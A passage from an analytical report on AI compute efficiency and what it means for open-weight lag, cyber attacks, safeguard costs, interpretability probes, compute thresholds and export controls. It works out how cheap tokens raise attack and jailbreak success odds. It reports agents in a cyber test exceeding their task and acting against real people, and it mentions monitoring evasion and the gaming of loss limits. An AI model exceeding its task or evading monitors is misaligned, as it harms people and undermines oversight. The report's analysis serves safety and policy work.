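One such quantity is the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Suppose a small developer's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a large developer's in 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. Their success rates on a single step differ by only 0.9 points, but the small developer's model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the large developer's a task of 693. If both models come to make a tenth as many mistakes, the gap on a single step shrinks to 0.09 points, while the task lengths grow to 693 and about 6,930 steps.

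The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Pilz and colleagues also expect small developers to catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits. Some dangerous capabilities may have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably reproduce a known software vulnerability, further improvement adds little to that danger, and many developers can eventually reach the same point. A lead remains valuable where people compete directly. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but a player with a stronger chess program still has an advantage over one with a weaker program.

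*Meek Models* presents evidence that models that are cheap to run were catching up with the best models, but it doesn't show the same for models that are cheap to train. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed remarkably. When they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training computation, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

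### How far behind open-weight models are

A more recent test is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Using a broad index of capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. When it repeated the comparison in May 2026, the average lag since January was four months.

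The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the lag grew again.

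Scores on public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model for public questions or accidentally include those questions in its training data. Such comparisons also miss closed models that companies use internally but haven't released.

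Open-weight models have kept up well over a longer period. SemiAnalysis reports that they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023. DeepSeek's V3 then matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models, and notes that their developers have worked with far smaller budgets.

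A developer with a fixed budget would have fallen further behind as the leading companies spent more. To avoid this, open-weight developers must have raised their own spending, used it better than the leaders, borrowed from the leaders' work, or combined these. They also operate at a large scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The three-month lag therefore shows how soon a few well-funded companies can catch up and let others download the result, not how soon a university could train such a model itself.

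People with a single consumer graphics card have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched the best models within a year. Epoch lists no newer estimate, so it isn't clear whether this still holds for agents, which need extra memory for long texts. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most about 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each, a fiftieth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's total. The card's owner therefore depends on developers fitting last year's capabilities into a much smaller model.

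### Why followers catch up

Software efficiency explains only part of this. A faster kernel that everyone can use gives everyone the same percentage gain, so a follower can match the leader's earlier models sooner, but the ratio between their computing resources stays the same. To close that gap, the follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader.

A developer can use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already paid for much of the trial and error. An essay that Epoch AI published soon after DeepSeek released R1 describes distillation as mostly an access effect, because it spreads existing capabilities but does little to create new ones. By contrast, according to the essay, the compressed attention cache in DeepSeek's V3 and its method of balancing the load on experts should help even at the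 largest scale. The leading companies could adopt both to improve their own best models.

Published research also saves later developers money. The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 left out earlier research and trial runs, and a company that starts from the published recipe can skip many of those. Separately, a company that doubles its stock of chips can catch up without any improvement in efficiency.

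The lag in months combines all of these causes. Even Mertens and colleagues can't fully separate them, because their estimate of a company's own efficiency includes its engineering, its data, and any stronger models it learned from. To find out how much software contributed, researchers would need to know each model's chip-hours, its number of operations, and how much of its training text came from other models. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, closed companies could lengthen the lag by preventing others from copying their models' answers, but this would have little effect if shared software is the main cause.

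Open models could also fall further behind closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. The developer of a downloaded model sees little of how people use it, so this advantage would be hard to copy.

### Cheaper computation can raise total spending

If better software halves the chip time each token needs, and people then use three times as many tokens, total chip time rises by half. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption of a resource. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the paradox to argue that DeepSeek's efficiency would not reduce demand for chips.

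In its essay, Epoch AI agrees with the conclusion but warns against treating the paradox as a law. More efficient use of water has often led people to consume more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money. For AI, the outcome depends on how easily it can replace other things people pay for, such as human work. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), a lower price raises AI's share of total spending.

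Spending on ordinary computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, as computation became vastly cheaper. Prices kept falling after that, but spending declined as a share of GDP, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Demand for chatbots could reach a similar limit. According to the essay, AI will probably avoid this limit if agents can take over a large part of human work.

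Spending on AI computation has risen more than 1,000-fold while algorithms have become more efficient, so greater efficiency does not always reduce spending. Efficiency may not have caused the rise, since investors might have paid for larger models anyway. But it plausibly contributed to spending on training, because getting more out of each operation makes a very large run more worthwhile.

### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

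In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It based the demand figure on the number of tokens Google processes and on an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. For supply, Epoch AI calculated how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6. The chips' total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so arithmetic speed limits supply in the long run.

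If supply and demand started out equal, demand would be nearly nine times supply after two years. In practice, prices would rise or the extra tokens would have to come from somewhere else. The supply figure assumes that the model and the software stay the same. If better software and smaller models together tripled each chip's output every year, supply would just keep up with demand. Tokens would also become cheaper, which could raise demand again through the rebound effect.

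The present balance between supply and demand is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It estimated possible demand by applying figures on AI use at Apple and Meta to all software engineers who use AI daily, which gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Existing chips could easily meet that demand with the shorter prompts but might fall far short with the longer ones.

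The estimate of 10-fold growth also has weaknesses. The counts combine input tokens with output tokens, which take much longer to produce, and don't show which models were used. If much of the growth came from small models that summarise search results, chip demand grew more slowly than token counts. Many providers also changed their prices over the same period, so part of the growth may be a response to cheaper tokens. Agents, by contrast, increase chip demand, because their long texts make each request take more computing. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, if it hasn't already begun.

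### Who gains at each stage

Cheaper training helps the largest spenders most at the frontier, because they can afford the large runs where scale-dependent methods work best and can combine shared improvements with secret ones. Smaller developers become able to afford older capabilities, and may do better by specialising. Pilz and colleagues point to companies whose small models trailed GPT-4 on general tests but beat it in narrower fields such as finance.

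Many more people can benefit from these gains by running a model that somebody else has trained, because they pay none of the training cost. At 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.6 TB and need at least six B300s, so a research group or a medium-sized company could run the model on one rented server with eight chips. Individuals can run smaller models on their own machines and get faster kernels and serving engines as free updates. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

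Serving millions of people favours companies with enough chips and enough traffic to keep them in use. Their customers can also benefit through lower prices. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In a chip shortage, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Even a company that had downloaded a free model would then have to outbid others for the chips to serve it.

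## What cheap inference means for attacks, testing and safeguards

When tokens get cheaper, a user with a fixed budget can make more attempts at a task or let the model reason longer on each attempt. Either can turn a task the model usually fails into one it usually completes, even if the model stays the same.

### More attempts for the same money

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

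$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.3 and a budget of $100, the chance depends on the price of an attempt as follows (the prices are invented):

| Price per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 30% |
| $33 | 3 | 66% |
| $20 | 5 | 83% |
| $10 | 10 | 97% |

Longer reasoning can also help by making each step more reliable. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean the model gets each step right about 96.3% of the time. Raising that to 98%, for example by having the model check its work, would increase the overall success rate to 52%.

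Cheap tokens help only if the model has some chance of success, and they help more if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An intruder usually knows when an attack has worked, whereas a patient who asks a model for a diagnosis a hundred times still has to work out which answer is right.

### The cost of an attack on a test network

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

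| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cheapest run cost about $50. Once a model succeeds nearly every time, a lower price mainly lets the same budget cover more targets. At median cost, $10,000 covers about 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models differ in ability as well as price, so we can't tell how much of the fall in cost came from better serving software.

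The conditions favoured the models. In the test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. The models had no login details, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. Still, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than these results show.

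The public version of Astra has safeguards, and OpenAI says it refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying can end up with a restricted account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces no such limits, but those models are about six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

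### Cheaper searches and tests

Defenders can use cheap tokens to find flaws in their own software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

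Cheap inference also helps safety testers, who can afford more runs and so estimate success rates more precisely. At the median cost, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. A hundred successes out of 100 would raise that lower bound to 97% and cost about $17,000.

Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $500,000. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls roughly 13-fold a year. If the price of a run fell that much, the same test would cost about $39,000.

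Cheaper tokens can also make an old test result out of date. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A model's failure on a test is therefore evidence about what it can do at a particular budget, and a later attacker may be able to afford more tokens.

Cheaper tokens lower the price of running a test, but they don't reduce the work of building it or making it safe. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time the AI Security Institute used it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier cyber test in which AI agents went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live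 monitoring before resuming most of its work.

### The arithmetic of a safeguard

Many AI companies run a classifier beside the main model, a smaller model that scores text for signs of misuse. Suppose a classifier with 2 billion parameters reads every token that passes through a model with 49 billion active parameters. By the rule of 2N operations per token, the extra arithmetic is

$$\frac{2 \times (2 \times 10^{9})}{2 \times (49 \times 10^{9})} \approx 4\%$$

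This assumes that the classifier reads each token once. Suppose it instead checks a 1,000-token answer to a 4,000-token prompt after every 100 tokens, rereading from the start of the prompt each time. It then reads 45,500 tokens instead of 5,000, and the overhead rises from 4% to 37%. Keeping the classifier's KV cache between checks avoids the rereading.

A lower price per token cuts the cost of both the model and the classifier, so the overhead stays at 4%. But if a company replaces the main model with one that has only 10 billion active parameters and keeps the same classifier, the overhead rises to 20%. The classifier also has to become more efficient to keep the overhead small.

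### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures.

They first replaced separate checks of the prompt and the answer with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. It multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The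 main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The savings follow from how often each part runs. Suppose sending all traffic to the large classifier uses 100 units of compute. The small classifier uses a third as much, so the two-stage version uses 33 units plus 10 for the traffic it passes to the large one, or 43 in total. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is 5.5 units. This is about an eighth of 43, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

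| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the previous safeguard's compute, not the main model's. If the previous generation added 23% to the main model's compute, the new system adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models, and the refusal rate of 0.073% in the table shows that the previous generation wasn't measured under the same conditions here as the original 2025 version.

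The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute use. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, five in 569,000 on the two-stage version and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, so the differences could be due to chance. The tests also covered only weapons-related questions. Even so, the computation required no longer seems a strong reason to leave out this kind of safeguard.

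### Reading a model's internals at full speed

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which fast serving engines often don't provide. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) points out that standard vLLM gives users no way to read or change attention weights or activations during inference. Two optimisations make this access difficult to add. First, fused attention kernels never store the attention weights, and other fused kernels don't store intermediate results. Second, engines record the sequence of kernels for a whole forward pass as a CUDA graph, which the chip can replay without waiting for the server's processor. Interpretability tools that run their own Python code between layers break this replay, so the processor has to launch every kernel separately.

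In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Their system, OrigaMI, compiles the interpretability code into the CUDA graph.

| Task | Method | Added time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one layer | TransformerLens | 443% |
| Steering one layer | NNsight | 154% |
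| Steering one layer | OrigaMI | 1.2% |
| Reading attention weights | Computing them again | 22.7% |
| Reading attention weights | OrigaMI's modified kernel | 4.9% |

The modified attention kernel saves only the weights above a chosen threshold. The weights in a row add up to one, so at most two can exceed 0.4, for example, however long the text is. The kernel can't compute the final weights until it has read the whole row, but a token's share can only fall as the running sum grows. It can therefore save every token whose share is above the threshold so far, then remove those that have fallen below it by the end.

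In the earlier example of softmax in two blocks, the second token has 80% of the weight after the first block, so the kernel saves it. The third token has 53% after the second block, so the kernel saves it too. By then the second token's weight has fallen to 27%, and the final check removes it.

Some tools can slow inference and use a lot of memory even in an optimised engine. A sparse autoencoder translates activations into a much longer list of features that researchers find easier to interpret. Across four models, running one on a single layer added 2.6–9.1% to the time per token, and running them on five layers added 13.5–42.8%. They also take memory from the KV cache. With five of them on a 70-billion-parameter model, the engine could run about 35 requests at once, compared with about 50 after OrigaMI switched them off and returned their memory to the cache.

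Researchers who want to keep the activations for later study are limited instead by how fast they can move data off the chip. Saving one list of 8,192 16-bit numbers per layer from a 64-layer model takes about 1 MB per token, or 10 GB per second at 10,000 tokens per second. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) copied the data to a separate buffer on the chip and moved it to the server's memory while the model kept running. This slowed offline jobs by 0.4–6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. If the link to the server can't keep up, the operator must either slow the model or drop some of the data.

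Saving a model's internal values as it runs can also change its output. Yu and colleagues found that saving the queries and keys in 16-bit numbers split up a fused operation and slightly altered the output. Saving most other values left the output identical to the last bit.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability methods as largely incompatible with realistic multi-chip inference for models above 10 billion parameters. The limit seems to come more from public tools than from the hardware, since Anthropic tested its probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. Outside researchers have had to choose between slow tools and writing their own serving code. OrigaMI and similar systems reduce this problem, but Blum and colleagues tested theirs on A100 chips with older models, so the slowdown could differ on today's largest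 systems.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now. He argues that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change.

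This argument is weaker for finding flaws than for repairing live systems. A software developer can search a copy of the code and test each fix there, getting much the same clear feedback as an attacker. One fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker pays for each target. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and cheaper tokens don't give them more staff to install them.

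In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because free hacking software was widely available and could run on cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks used no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and standard security practices could have prevented nearly all of them.

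Cheap inference seems to favour attackers most against organisations that don't fix known weaknesses. Provider safeguards, however cheap, don't protect these organisations from someone running an open-weight model. Well-resourced defenders have the advantage of earlier access. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, while open-weight models are still months behind. A company with that access could spend a few hundred dollars searching its own network for weaknesses before most attackers have a comparable model, but this helps only if it has people to fix what the search finds.

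## Export controls, compute thresholds and limits on AI help

Defenders keep their head start only while few organisations have a comparable model. Governments try to lengthen that period, or at least use it, by imposing requirements on the largest training runs and limiting chip exports. Anthropic has also restricted the help one of its models gives other AI developers. More efficient software weakens some of these measures much more than others.

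### What the laws count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

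California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

Both laws count more than pretraining. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving computation to a later stage of training. But neither law counts the computation used to run the model for users after release, so a model that solves harder problems by reasoning ten times as long has the same training total.

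DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. If Llama 3.1 405B was trained on a similar amount of text, its pretraining took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below California's.

### How a threshold erodes

Faster kernels don't affect these totals, but better data and model designs do. Suppose such improvements make training three times as efficient every year. A capability that first took 10²⁵ operations needs far fewer two years later:

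$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. The decline would be slower at the 1.9-fold annual gain that Patel and Han found in small experiments, where a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations would still take 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

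A model's design alone can determine whether its training compute is above or below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took well under that amount, but training a dense model with the same total number of parameters on the same text would have taken 6 × 10²⁵.

### What a threshold is for

The usual defence of thresholds is that they identify the largest developers, however capable a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is in a given year. As long as the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, their models are the ones whose dangers nobody has had a chance to study. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. A company with enough money for such a run can also pay for safety tests.

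On this view the threshold is a first filter, and closer examination corrects its mistakes. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

A fixed threshold still serves this purpose less well over time. Suppose the largest developer trains with 10²⁶ operations in year 0, a small one uses a hundredth as many, and both triple their computation and efficiency every year.

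| Year | Needed for a capability that first took 10²⁵ | Largest developer's run | Small developer's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The small developer reaches the capability just after year 1 but doesn't cross the EU's threshold until just after year 2. For about a year, it has a model as capable as the ones the law originally covered, without the same automatic duties. After that the law covers it too, although it is still a hundredth of the leader's size.

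Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what they want it to cover. To keep covering models of the same capability, they would have to cut it to a third of its value every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²² operations, an eightieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and would cover many small companies and perhaps some universities. If they want to cover only the largest developers, they would have to raise it as training runs grow.

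The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that take efficiency into account. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and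 monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Under a limit on operations, a company with better methods can keep improving its model without using more computation. Under a limit on loss, the same methods bring it to the limit sooner. The scaling law in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives a rough idea of the difference. Tripling efficiency at a fixed number of operations multiplies the part of the loss above the floor of 1.7 by

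$$3^{-0.155} \approx 0.84$$

So after two years of efficiency tripling annually, a developer that stayed within its limit on operations would have cut that part of the loss by 29%, while a limit on loss would have allowed no reduction. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, writing personally under the name Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) to computation for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

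Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but Anthropic's overall capability score for it was 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

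Companies could also game the measure, because such a limit would give them a reason to want poor test scores. Kaplan argues that developers can, at almost no cost, change training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For example, a developer might leave one kind of code out of pretraining and teach it in the next stage. The base model would then do badly on a test of that code, while the finished model might lose little.

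Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

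Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on loss would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether the test text was code, web pages or other pretraining data.

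If the 52% also held for the leading closed models, progress that now takes one year would take about 1.9 years under a limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. That is probably the most a limit could slow progress, because the open-weight developers in the data were free to improve their base models too. A company that couldn't do so would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

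Loss is harder for outsiders to check than computation. An inspector can estimate a company's total operations from its chips and their power use, but needs the base model to measure its loss. Because companies use different tokens and training data, a single loss threshold could also be stricter for one company than for another. Mowshowitz suggests starting with how loss changes within each company's series of models, where these differences matter less. Combining measures seems more promising than using any one alone, since moving work into reinforcement learning doesn't reduce the operations that the laws count or the finished model's capability score.

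### Whether efficient software defeats chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and people often cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that good software can get around these restrictions. The rules had limited only the speed of the links between DeepSeek's H800 chips, and DeepSeek's software made up for the slow links.

In October 2023, the US government tightened the rules to cover the H800 too. Software can do much less to make up for a shortage of computing power. If chips already run at 35% of their peak, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, even a perfect program would make training only 2.9 times as fast. Further gains have to come from better data and model designs.

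The shortage of arithmetic capacity is now much larger than that. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be running. From Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that these held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

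Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. On that basis, the Horinger site is equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between about 3% and 12% if only the Huawei estimate is treated as uncertain. Even running at its full peak speed, Horinger couldn't match the output of Colossus 2 if Colossus 2 ran at more than about 7% of its own peak.

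Horinger is only one site, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it, but the national figures also point to a shortage. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together these equal about 690,000 H100s, some 60% of Colossus 2 alone. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September, Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeded supply and the company shelved its plans to sell them worldwide. Better code can reduce the number of chips a job needs, but a company still has to get those chips.

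Supply is growing. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre for at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT, the chip on which Huawei demonstrated its software for DeepSeek-V4. But Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to the export controls, though Huawei might have lagged somewhat without them.

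Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train a powerful model. If its chips ran at 35% of their peak, as DeepSeek's did, the site would perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It could repeat V3's pretraining in about 33 hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{2.8 \times 10^{19}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or 41 days. At 20% utilisation, it would take 72 days. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about three days at 35%. Nobody outside Huawei has shown that its software can keep a whole site this busy on one job, but even the slower figure is short enough to be practical.

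The controls therefore limit how much AI work a country can do more than they limit whether it can train a given model. In the 41 days Horinger takes to complete one training run, Colossus 2 could complete 14. A company with more computation can test more ideas, generate more text for reinforcement learning, run more agents and serve more customers.

### Gaining from efficiency and staying behind

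Suppose one country has 100 units of computation and its rival has 1,400. A new method that doubles what each unit can do lets the first country train models it couldn't train before, but if both countries adopt the method, the rival still has 14 times as much computation. If efficiency triples each year and both stocks of chips stay constant, the first country is about 2.4 years behind, by the same logic as for small and large developers.

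The ratio falls only if the country with fewer chips gains more from a method than its rival. This can happen when engineers write software to compensate for a weakness that only their own chips have, or when they keep a discovery secret. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, so American companies can use them too. Leading companies also keep some discoveries secret. Willison (2026) quotes a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock-market listing, in which co-founder Tom Brown describes discoveries called "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, 100 units of chips can train a model that would otherwise need 400. If the rival in the example had such a multiplier to itself, its advantage would grow from 14-fold to 56-fold.

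Yet Chinese models trail the best American ones by much less than 2.4 years. Even the longer estimates of the lag for open-weight models are under a year. So either computation matters less than this simple formula implies, or Chinese developers have other ways to catch up. Besides distillation and published research, they can use chips outside China. They can also concentrate their computation on a few training runs, while American companies use much of theirs to serve customers.

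Efficiency gains will eventually defeat export controls meant to keep China from ever reaching a particular capability. The case for the controls is stronger if the aim is to limit how many large training runs and agents China can support at once.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Methods for making thousands of weaker chips work as one machine could be valuable to other countries that can't buy Nvidia's best chips. But the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it wouldn't stop the spread of methods like those DeepSeek has published.

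### Anthropic's limit on help with AI development

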